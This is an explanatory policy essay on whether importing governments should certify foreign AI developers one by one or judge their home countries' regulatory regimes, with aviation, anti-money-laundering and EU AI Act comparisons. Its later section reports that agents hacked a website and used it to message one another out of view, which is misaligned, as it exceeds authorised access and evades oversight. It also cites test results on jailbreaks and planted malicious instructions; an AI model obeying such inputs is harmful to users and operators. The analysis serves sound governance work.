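# Certifying individual foreign AI developers versus whole national regimes

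## The choice between judging the firm and judging its country

A country that sets safety rules for advanced AI has to decide how to grant foreign companies market access, meaning permission to sell or offer AI models or services to customers there. It can judge each company by checking its records, questioning its staff and testing its models. Or it can judge whether the company's home country regulates AI well enough, and admit or exclude every company based there. The dispute is over which of the two a government should judge before granting access. A group of countries with common rules, such as the European Union, faces the same decision.

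### Why the question comes up

Few countries build the strongest AI models, but people nearly everywhere use them. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, from late 2025, found that the top 200 models came from developers in only seven countries: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. The United States and China together hosted 86% of the world's data center capacity. Generative AI is also widely used outside those seven countries. Microsoft (2026) estimated, from its own product data with adjustments, that 63.4% of people aged 15 to 64 in Singapore and 48.6% in Norway were using it as of March 2026. In its report on the second half of 2025, Microsoft (2026) described DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as growing more popular across Africa, helped by partnerships with firms such as Huawei. Most governments therefore have citizens who depend on models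 that another government regulates, if any government does.

A developer's home state is the country whose law and regulators govern it, and home states regulate AI very differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that South Korea has a framework law, while Japan and Singapore rely on voluntary tools. These two approaches differ from each other as much as either differs from the EU's. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted bills with mandatory obligations. Jurisdictions in the sample with more developed AI industries tended to choose voluntary approaches, though the paper leaves open whether this pattern holds generally. If it does, an importer should expect a fair share of capable models to come from places with largely voluntary rules.

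A weak-regime state is a home state whose AI safety rules or enforcement fall short of what the importing side requires. One importer may therefore find a regime weak that another finds adequate. A country with strong safety laws but no inspectors can also be a weak-regime state.

A country with strict rules cannot ignore such places. Trager, Kreps and Harack point out in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that AI can do harm across borders and that its supply chains run through many countries. But a national regulator has little power abroad. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined twenty mechanisms for governing how companies run trained models and judged that a single country could use sixteen of them on its own. All sixteen bind a foreign provider only when it sells or operates inside that country. Access to customers is the main thing a foreign developer wants that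 the importing country controls, so the country can set conditions on that access.

How much a developer will do for access to a market depends partly on the market's size. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, warns that overly strict rules could deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce global risk.

The EU has gone furthest in using access this way. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A recital quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives preventing circumvention as one reason for covering foreign providers. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before entering the market, which gives the regulator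 someone within its legal reach. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission has been able to request information and model access from providers of the most advanced models, require measures against risk, fine them up to 3% of global turnover, and have them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Three weeks later the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers.

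None of these powers depends on how well the home country regulates. For commercial developers, the EU examines the provider and its models. Article 2 calls for a judgement of the country in only one case. It exempts foreign public authorities that use AI in law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU if their country provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

### Three things a government can judge

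The unit of certification is what a government judges when it grants access. It can be a model, a developer or a national regime, and each requires different evidence.

To judge a model, a government needs model evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Testers might ask it for help with a biological weapon, have it try to break into a computer network, or check whether it keeps refusing a request when a user persists. The results apply only to the version of the model that the testers used.

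Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a single product is too narrow a target for regulation. A developer might guard an important algorithm poorly and let a foreign power steal it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the people and other systems around the model. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for example when a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge is combined with a weaker model that has some. Testing only the product on sale would miss most of these risks.

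Developer-level certification grants access to one developer based on evidence about its own practices and models. It normally includes model evaluations, but it also examines how the whole firm works, usually through an audit, an independent check of the developer's records, staff and procedures against a stated standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, suggests what certification might cover beyond model evaluations. The frameworks it compares call for developers to disclose a safety plan, look for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Nearly all require developers to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many also require incident reports, which New York's RAISE Act requires within 72 hours.

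Certifiers in other industries already separate procedures from products. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends that AI firms obtain two certificates, one for the management system (under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001) and one for the product. The pairing makes sense because a firm can follow orderly procedures and still release a bad model, or release one good model by luck without any procedures.

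Whether the firm matters more than the product depends on how the risk can change after the sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, while a drug maker's later conduct rarely makes a drug riskier once it has left the factory. American law accordingly regulates finance largely by firm and medicines primarily by product. They liken frontier AI to banking because a widely used system needs constant monitoring against new attacks. Their paper concerns which companies a domestic law should cover. A domestic regulator can send officers to the developer's offices, while a foreign one may need the consent of the developer or its home state. But the point about risk also applies to importers, and one worried about theft, sabotage and in-house use still needs information about the firm.

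The unit of certification is separate from the threshold that brings a developer into the scheme. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (such as its headcount) or on the model's cost, performance, or impact (such as its number of commercial users). Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending. They prefer this to a threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, because small models such as OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many larger ones in mathematics and coding while almost certainly staying under the compute threshold in a vetoed California bill. A government could still use a compute threshold to decide who must apply, and then judge the applicant's whole business.

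The remaining option is to judge the national regime. A jurisdiction-level finding is a decision on whether a country's rules and enforcement are good enough, and it applies to every developer based there. A country passes if it has a comparable regime, meaning rules and enforcement that achieve about the same protection as the importer's own, though not necessarily by the same means. The evidence is the kind lawyers and civil servants collect, such as statutes and the regulator's powers, staff, budget and record of acting against firms. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body to certify states in this way.

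*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows what such an assessment might look like. It sorts countries' arrangements for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, into five tiers. Any policy specific to agents is enough for the middle tier, but the top two also require regulatory action. Its checklist for cross-border enforcement includes whether the national accreditation body has joined a mutual recognition arrangement and whether the country has signed an AI cooperation agreement with another. The assessors find the answers through public searches, so an official could do this without visiting a laboratory or testing a model. However, a signed agreement is poor evidence of what happens inside any particular company.

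### Carbon, medicines, aircraft and shrimp

Governments have met the same choice with other goods.

- Carbon: the EU's border charge on goods such as steel can use verified emissions data from the individual installation that made them.
- Medicines: the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs product by product and also inspects factories abroad.
- Aircraft: the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a design and, separately, a manufacturer's production of copies, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains, while the International Civil Aviation Organization monitors whether countries adopt good rules, in the account of *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).
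- Shrimp: in the 1990s the United States shut out shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, even when the boat in question had used turtle-safe nets.

Aviation uses all three units at once, and this is widely accepted. But every one of these trades has limits as a comparison for AI. Steel and shrimp stay as they were when they passed customs, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it the day after an inspection.

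### Three invented developers

Developer A is careful but based in a state with a weak regulatory regime. It tests its models before release, guards their weights closely and investigates when something goes wrong. No law requires this. No regulator has checked its work, so outsiders have only A's own account and the reports of anyone A has invited to review it.

Developer B is careless but is based in a strong-regime state, which has a demanding law and a competent regulator. B files its documents on time, but its testers get only a few days with each model, and too many contractors can copy the weights. The regulator has not noticed, perhaps because it has had no reason to look at B yet.

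Developer C has put the model it exports through every test the strict market requires, but it has hardly tested another model that it sells at home and uses in its own offices. This is a form of reshuffling, which means sending the compliant product to the strict market and the rest elsewhere, with no change in total harm. C can do this whatever its home state's reputation, as long as that state allows the second model.

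C is also the developer for whom legal definitions matter most. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models a company never releases publicly, even though its exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market seems to exclude them. Even if the Act applies, the regulator would first have to learn that the second model exists.

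Which of the three would be admitted if the importer tested only the model on offer? Which would be admitted after an audit of the developer, and would the auditor be allowed to see C's second model? Which would be admitted based on a finding about the home state?

### Four tests

An importer can put four tests to any of these units.

Accuracy is how often the decision matches the facts about the developer. An importing government can err by admitting a developer that falls short of its standard or by excluding one that meets it. A wrongful exclusion deprives a firm of customers and those customers of a product, while one careless developer at the frontier might do damage on a much larger scale, so a government could reasonably accept more wrongful exclusions. Accuracy also declines over time because firms, models and regulators change after the decision.

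A sound judgement needs money, skilled staff and access, whoever provides them. Skilled staff may be the scarcest of these. The EU's unit had 36 people a few days before its powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, as cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* But there are few firms to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, which weakens the usual argument that judging a country saves work.

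Governments have ways to spend less on certification. One is to set a default treatment, such as exclusion or an assumed bad score, for firms that supply no verified data about themselves, which leaves the firm to produce the proof. Another is a reliance arrangement, in which a government agrees to accept another country's inspection reports instead of doing its own inspections.

The test of incentives is how firms and governments would behave once they knew the rule. If only whole regimes were certified, A might drop its precautions because they could never win it access. If firms were certified individually, A's home state might not bother to write a law, since its best firms could get in without one. That government would be free-riding, meaning it would benefit from other countries' safety efforts, or from access to their markets, without taking on the burden of regulating. Firms can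 also move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which is critical of the argument, reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Whether moving would benefit a firm depends a good deal on whether the firm or its country is certified, because moving changes a firm's home state but not its models.

Judging the country can be unfair to a developer, which cannot write its home state's laws and may have little influence over the people who do. It can also be unfair to governments, since a country with few AI specialists may fail the assessment for lack of money and staff, however much it wants to regulate.

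## What a finding about a whole country claims

When a government certifies a foreign country, it vouches for companies that it has not examined. Trager and colleagues made the fullest case for doing this in 2023, when they proposed an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". Governments that joined would trade in AI only with certified states.

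### The proposed certifier

The organisation would check whether a state had written the international standards into its laws and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch what those laws might contain. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations, a threshold regulators would have to revise as algorithms improved. The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Large data centres would need licences too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The state would issue all of these licences, and the international organisation would judge whether the state's licensing system works.

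Participating states would enforce certification through trade rules. Each state would admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in the product's supply chain held a certificate, and it could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified states. Read literally, the import rule would cover even a car whose engineers had used a model from an uncertified state.

Each government would rather leave the work of enforcing such a ban to others, so the proposal makes enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from uncertified developers would risk losing its own certificate, and therefore its exports. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch, and that if a key state left, the agreement might shrink to a voluntary one or collapse. In AI, the United States or China could probably cause that alone by leaving.

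The proposal also tries to protect technical secrets. To check a frontier model properly, an inspector may have to see how the developer trained it, and rival companies and governments want that information. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspection to each state's own regulator, which would act as a "firewall" between developers and the international body. Some secrets could still leak, because writing good standards also requires frontier knowledge. For instance, standard-setters need to know how efficient the best algorithms are to set a sensible computation threshold. A state could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but other states might then find it less convincing.

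The firewall has another drawback, which the proposal discusses less. An assessor who cannot look inside a developer can read the regulator's inspection reports but cannot easily tell whether the inspections were any good. The proposal calls for states to share information about their regulation, but a regulator is least likely to share its most sensitive findings, which may be the best evidence of how well it works.

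Many states could not staff a regulator of this kind. At their request, the organisation would directly monitor companies under their jurisdiction. It would do the technical work and the state would impose any penalties. Trager and colleagues expect this to be cheaper than building a national agency. They also mention making such monitoring a condition of trade, but warn that this would be controversial and might make the country certificate less valuable. So even the main proposal for judging states includes inspecting individual firms where a state cannot do so itself.

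### The models: aviation and money laundering

The proposal borrows from bodies that already assess states, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee aviation. Its auditors work from a standard list of questions (790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024) on subjects such as legislation, staff training and the inspection of airlines. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. The average score was 68.67% at the end of 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

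ICAO leaves enforcement to national authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the FAA began to design a programme that assesses foreign aviation authorities rather than individual airlines, according to its *Order 8430.24A*. An airline's application to fly to the United States can prompt an assessment of its home authority. The FAA then puts the country in Category 1 if its oversight meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. One rating can cover several states that share a regulator. In April 2025, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed six Eastern Caribbean countries together in Category 2.

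A 2022 policy statement in the Federal Register offers evidence that the programme works. The first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities, but by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. That figure probably overstates the programme's success, because the FAA removes countries from the list once they have no flights to the United States and little contact with the agency. Trager and colleagues instead cite the fall in aviation accidents worldwide, from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous growth in traffic. But ICAO started its audits only in 1999, and it attributes later improvements partly to better technology.

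The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes two lists of countries with weak controls. Countries on its "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses on a schedule. The "black list" consists of Iran, North Korea and Burma. The FATF asks governments for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only for extra checks on Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Leaving the grey list can take years. The Democratic Republic of the Congo promised reforms in October 2022 and came off the list in October 2026.

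Both the FAA and the FATF usually impose measures milder than an import ban. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica after a 2018 assessment, the country's airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. In its grey-list statement, FATF (2026) does not ask for extra checks on the countries listed, and says that its standards do not envisage cutting off entire classes of customers. Shipping is stricter, since ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall out of compliance. The AI proposal would exclude every developer in an uncertified state, so a mistaken finding would do more harm than a mistaken grey listing does.

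### From the regime to the developer

A favourable finding about a whole country rests on the argument that its developers are safe enough because its rules are adequate and its regulator enforces them.

The rules are the easiest part to check because an assessor can read them, but governments can pass laws without doing much to apply them. FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations against money laundering, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and colleagues cite this rise as encouraging for AI. Yet the same report found effective supervision in only 10% of countries and criticised a "tick box" approach to law-making. An importer that looked only at the laws would have approved seven or eight countries for every one that supervised effectively. FATF (2025) says its new round of evaluations gives more weight to results.

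Aviation shows a similar but smaller gap. ICAO found that countries scored an average of 78.3% for their primary legislation, but 63.1% for surveillance and 57.1% for resolving safety problems. The scores also go out of date. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same countries, 50 scores had risen, by about 21 points on average, and 39 had fallen, by about 15. According to the Federal Register notice, the FAA considers its information about a country unreliable after two years unless it has had working contact with that country's authority. AI regulators are mostly new and small, so their quality could change faster than that of aviation authorities.

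Even if a country's rules are adequate and its regulator enforces them, the finding is about its developers in general, while the importer is admitting particular ones. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* warns that a significant safety concern about a state does not necessarily mean that its airlines are deficient. A good score shows that a state is able to oversee its airlines, but one of them may still be skimping on safety.

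Developer B, for example, is the careless firm in the strong-regime state. Its regulator has not looked closely at it, so an importer that relied on the finding about the country would let B in.

The rules in Developer A's country are inadequate, so the argument for admitting that country's developers fails. But this does not show that A, a careful firm, is unsafe. To justify barring A, the importer must also claim either that developers take no care unless the law makes them, or that outsiders cannot tell which developers are careful. A is a counterexample to the first claim. The second is more serious, and its truth depends on how much an importer can verify about a single firm.

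Real developers also differ a good deal within one country. Nationality was a poor guide to the grade among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which failed three companies, from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral). Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, so the gap between these two American companies was about eleven times the gap between xAI and DeepSeek, which scored 0.47. The scores draw on public data and on what companies chose to tell the institute. Mistral received its grade a month before the EU's enforcement powers began, so its failure is weak evidence of what enforced EU law can achieve.

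The small number of developers makes this worse. A country's average means more when it covers dozens of airlines than when it covers one or two AI developers. If a country has a single frontier developer, an assessor can judge enforcement there largely by how the regulator has treated that company, which requires much of the same evidence as certifying the developer itself.

### Counting the mistakes

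An invented example shows when judging the country is more accurate than judging each developer. An importer deals with two states, one with a strong regime and one with a weak regime, and each has five developers. Four are adequate in the strong state and one is adequate in the weak state. If the importer judges countries, it admits everyone from the strong state and no one from the weak one, so it makes two mistakes by admitting one inadequate developer and barring one adequate developer.

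Now suppose the importer tests each firm and has a 10% chance of misjudging it, whether the firm is good or bad. With ten firms, it will make one mistake on average.

| Method | Bad firms admitted | Good firms barred | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the country | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Testing firms, 10% error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Testing firms, 20% error | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two methods are equally accurate when the firm-level test errs 20% of the time, because 20% of firms differ from their country's label. If countries were more uniform, with 95% of firms adequate in the strong state and 5% in the weak one, a firm-level test would be more accurate only if it erred less than 5% of the time.

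The example favours the country method by assuming that the importer has labelled both countries correctly. If the importer instead has a 10% chance of getting each country wrong, the expected total rises from 2 mistakes to 2.6, because a wrong label produces four mistakes in a country rather than one. Firm-level testing would then be at least as accurate with an error rate of up to 26%.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Developers have a reason to prepare for tests, so a firm-level test may pass bad firms more often than it fails good ones. If it passed 30% of the bad firms and failed 10% of the good ones, it would admit 1.5 bad firms and bar 0.5 good ones on average. The total is again two mistakes, but an importer that mainly fears a careless developer would do better to judge the country.

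All these rates are invented. The real ones are hard to measure because a wrongly admitted developer may go years without an accident, and a wrongly barred one gets no chance to prove itself in the market. The example still shows that an importer would need to know how much developers vary within each country and how often its own tests give the wrong result before choosing.

### Who can make a developer stop

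The best reason to judge the state is that a developer may change after its audit. Reviewers for the safety index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An importer that had certified a company partly because of such a pledge would have to repeat the certification.

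For harms that cross borders, a home state's powers over a certified firm matter more than an importing state's. The home state can search the firm's offices, prosecute its managers or order it to stop training a model. Under the licensing system that Trager and colleagues describe, it could also withdraw the firm's licence, and data centers would then have to stop supplying the firm with computing power. The importing state's main threat is to close its own market. This protects its customers from the product but does little about a dangerous model that the firm runs elsewhere or weights that someone has already stolen.

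Losing a large market can be a serious threat, and the EU can also fine providers and order recalls whatever their home state does. An importer with a small market has much less leverage, so it has more reason to care about the home state.

A government may also have powers that it does not use. Resolving safety problems was the weakest part of aviation oversight in the ICAO audits, and its score rose only from 55.1% in 2014 to 57.1% in 2024. Scores for qualified technical staff rose by 14.7 points over the same period. Governments seem to find it easier to train inspectors than to get the problems they find fixed. They may be even more reluctant to make an AI company fix problems if they hope the company will beat its foreign rivals.

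A state that can compel a developer to be careful can also compel it to hand over its weights or remove a safeguard. An importer on bad terms with that state might reasonably prefer a developer whose government has less control over it.

These replies weaken the argument without defeating it. An importer that admits A depends on A's continued good will and its wish to keep its customers, because A's government could not step in. No audit of A's current practices removes that risk. But the argument shows only that the importer needs to know whether some government can stop this developer and whether it would, which is a narrower question than whether a country's whole regime is comparable. In B's case, a government can stop the developer, but it is unclear whether it would, since the regulator has never had to try.

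### Which country a developer belongs to

A finding about a country is useful only if the importer can tell which developers belong to that country. This is fairly simple for airlines, because the FAA goes by which country's aviation authority certifies and oversees the carrier. An AI developer can be harder to place, because it might register in one country, answer to a parent company in another, train its models in a rented data center in a third and serve customers from a fourth. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

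Trager and colleagues do not settle which jurisdictions need a certificate. In one place they propose that importers require every jurisdiction in the supply chain to hold one, and in another that importers require developers to train their models in a certified jurisdiction. The licences they describe for models, companies and data centers could also come from different states.

Each possible test has drawbacks:

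- **Incorporation** is easy to check in a public register, but a developer can change it by filing papers.
- **The training site** is harder to fake, since large data centers are difficult to hide or move. But with most of the world's data centers in the United States and China, many developers that rent computing power would count as American or Chinese, even if their staff, safety tests and stored weights were somewhere else. A developer could also take an open model from an uncertified state and finish training it in a certified one.
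- **Hosting** determines which government can most easily switch off the service. A developer can move it quickly, though, and it reveals nothing about how the developer built or tested the model.
- **The parent company** has the power to give orders, but its government may have no inspectors where the laboratory works.

The effect of a developer's relocation depends on which test the importer uses. A careless developer in a state with a weak regime might set up a subsidiary in a certified state and sell through it. If the importer goes by place of incorporation, the developer gains access as soon as the paperwork is complete, without changing how it works. If the developer also moves its staff, model weights and training, the new regulator gains real authority over it. Importers should welcome such a move, though they might wait to grant access until the new regulator has inspected the company,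 since it brings its old models and habits with it.

Aviation has a version of this problem. Airlines can rent planes with their crews to carriers in other countries, an arrangement called a wet lease. The FAA counts such leases among the risks it considers when choosing which countries to reassess, according to the Federal Register notice.

If every state in the chain had to hold a certificate, a developer would gain nothing by cheaply moving one part of its business. The requirement would also exclude many more firms. If four in five states held certificates and each of a developer's four links were in a state chosen at random, the developer would pass only about 41% of the time.

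If the importer's main concern is whether anyone can stop the developer, the home state should be the one whose government can reach the people who control the weights. The importer could ask the developer to name that state, then ask the state's regulator to confirm that it accepts responsibility. ICAO treats delegation in a similar way. A state may delegate inspections to a regional body or another country, but ICAO holds the state responsible for the result and expects it to keep enough staff to deal with whoever does the work. A developer that no regulator accepts responsibility for would have no home state for this purpose, and the importer could admit it only on evidence about the developer itself.

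## What can be verified about a single AI developer

If no regulator takes responsibility for a developer, it can gain market access only on evidence about itself. An importer can test the developer's models, audit its practices, or compare its published commitments with its conduct. All three require access to the developer's models and operations, which developers have good commercial reasons to limit.

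| Access | What an examiner can check | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | How the service now on sale answers requests | Unreleased models, security, next week's version |
| Model weights | What the model can do once someone strips out its safeguards | The filters around the live service, the developer's other models |
| Internal records and systems | Test results, incidents, in-house use, who can copy the weights | Whatever the developer never wrote down or kept out of view |
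| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | What staff do not know or are afraid to mention |

### Tests on models

An official can open an ordinary customer account and send a model thousands of requests, perhaps without the developer ever knowing. This tests the whole service, including any filters that block dangerous requests before they reach the model, which is what matters for protecting customers. But the official cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, so the test does not show how the model would behave if someone stole the weights and ran it without the filters.

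A model can refuse every dangerous request in a test and still answer some later. If a tester sends n dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 refusals, that limit is 0.3%, so a service that receives 10,000 such requests a day could still give about 30 dangerous answers daily. The limit holds only if the tester's requests resemble those of real attackers, who keep inventing new ones.

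A tester with the model's weights can learn more than one without them. It can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, to measure what someone who stole the weights could get the model to do. It can also run tests on its own machines, where the developer cannot see the questions and prepare for them next time. A developer that keeps its weights secret will be reluctant to give them to a foreign government, but many Chinese developers publish theirs.

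In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The most secure of the DeepSeek models, R1-0528, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested agents built on the models by planting malicious instructions in their simulated tasks. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents using the American frontier models.

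An importer could reasonably act on gaps that wide. But the figures are about released models, so an importer cannot learn from them whether DeepSeek knew of the weakness, what its staff use in-house or how it guards models it has not released.

CAISI was comparing a foreign company with its American rivals, so other countries need to trust CAISI's independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That does not make the DeepSeek results wrong. Because the weights are public, another government can repeat the tests, which is a better safeguard than a promise of independence. Outsiders can do the same for a closed model only if its developer agrees.

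Testing every new release takes a lot of people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a testing requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up. But it counted only about five frontier labs, and suggested that with so few, government assessors might be faster and more independent than private ones. A small importing country would still struggle to test the releases of five labs.

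### Audits of practices

An auditor can check how a developer controls access to its model weights, which no test of the models could do. The auditor can ask who is allowed to copy the weights, compare that list with the access logs, and then ask an engineer whether anyone gets around the controls. This would probably catch Developer B, the careless firm whose contractors have too much access and whose home regulator has not noticed. It could also clear Developer A, which has kept careful records that no official has read.

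An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety rules and whether those rules are any good. A firm with lax rules can easily pass an audit of compliance alone. Assessing the rules requires much more judgement, because the auditor must decide how much risk is acceptable and which precautions reduce it, and two competent auditors could disagree.

Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors that the companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). An assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. An importer could reduce this problem by choosing the assessor itself and charging the developer for the work.

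The word "audited" can also mean anything from a week of interviews to permanent access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these kinds of audit. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An importer could demand a higher level from developers whose models are more dangerous or whom it has less reason to trust. The level would describe how thorough the audit was, so a developer could still do badly in an audit at the highest level.

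Requiring developers to pass both a model test and an audit admits fewer inadequate developers but bars more adequate ones. Among the ten developers from the earlier example, five adequate and five inadequate, a test that passes 30% of the inadequate ones and fails 10% of the adequate ones would make two mistakes on average. If the importer also required an audit with the same error rates, and the audit's errors were independent of the test's, only 9% of inadequate developers would pass both, but 19% of adequate developers would fail at least one. The importer would then admit 0.45 inadequate developers and bar 0.95 adequate ones on average, for a total of 1.4 mistakes.

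That is an improvement, especially for an importer that mainly fears careless developers. But the errors are probably not independent, since a firm that hides something from testers is likely to hide it from auditors too. The actual error rates are unknown because so few AI developers have had an audit they did not arrange themselves.

### Commitments compared with conduct

Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers they look for and what they will do if they find them. CSIS sees an emerging consensus among regulators in favour of requiring one. Anyone can check a published framework against the developer's public behaviour, without permission and at almost no expense.

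The method is better at exposing broken promises than at confirming kept ones. If a developer promises to publish test results with each release and then releases a model without them, the breach is obvious. If it promises to guard its weights closely and no theft comes to light, it may have kept the promise, been lucky, or failed to disclose a theft.

OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website in May 2026 and turned it into a message board for one another. The public learned of this in September, weeks after OpenAI officials did, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). During those weeks, an auditor with access to internal incident reports might have found the incident, but anyone comparing OpenAI's commitments with its public record would have missed it.

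Promises to hold back are even harder to check. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising a slower pace and suspended training of its strongest models that month. Top AI executives also signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump on 29 September. Customers cannot see whether a developer has stopped training an unreleased model. An auditor could examine the firm's computer activity and its bills for rented computing power, but only if the firm gave it access.

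### The FRONTIER Act as a worked example

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American plan for checking developers one by one. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is not law, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it.

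The bill covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A foreign developer that sells such a model to Americans would have the same duties as one in California. These duties grow with the developer's size.

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
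| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below. The spending test for a large developer works out to about $333 million a year, a third of the threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan gave as an example.

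Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor may see records, systems and staff, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must pay the auditor the same amount regardless of the audit's result. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. These limits make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's conclusions afterwards.

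For very large developers, a licensed verifier has the harder task of judging whether the framework and practices are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves much room for disagreement, since a verifier must weigh benefits such as better medicines against risks such as a small chance of a biological attack. The verifier reports at least every six months and must describe any important limits on its access. It also covers risks from models that the developer uses only in-house.

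Verifiers would have mixed incentives. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But a catastrophe would rarely expose it to lawsuits, because the bill makes it immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The duty to hire a verifier starts only after the government has licensed one with room for a new client. If no verifier qualified, even the largest developers would go without this assessment.

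The bill leaves some problems with foreign developers unresolved. It counts only AI spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", so a company that rents data centers and pays engineers in its own country could argue that most of its budget does not count. It might then stay in the lowest tier, with no compulsory audit, while an American rival with the same budget had to hire a verifier. A developer that gives its models away might also earn too little to count as large. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would help any developer that learned to build dangerous models cheaply.

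The definition of a model leaves another gap because it includes only models that someone makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce. It might exclude Developer C's second model, which the company sells in its home country and uses in its own offices. If a verifier asked to see that model, Developer C could object that it is outside U.S. jurisdiction.

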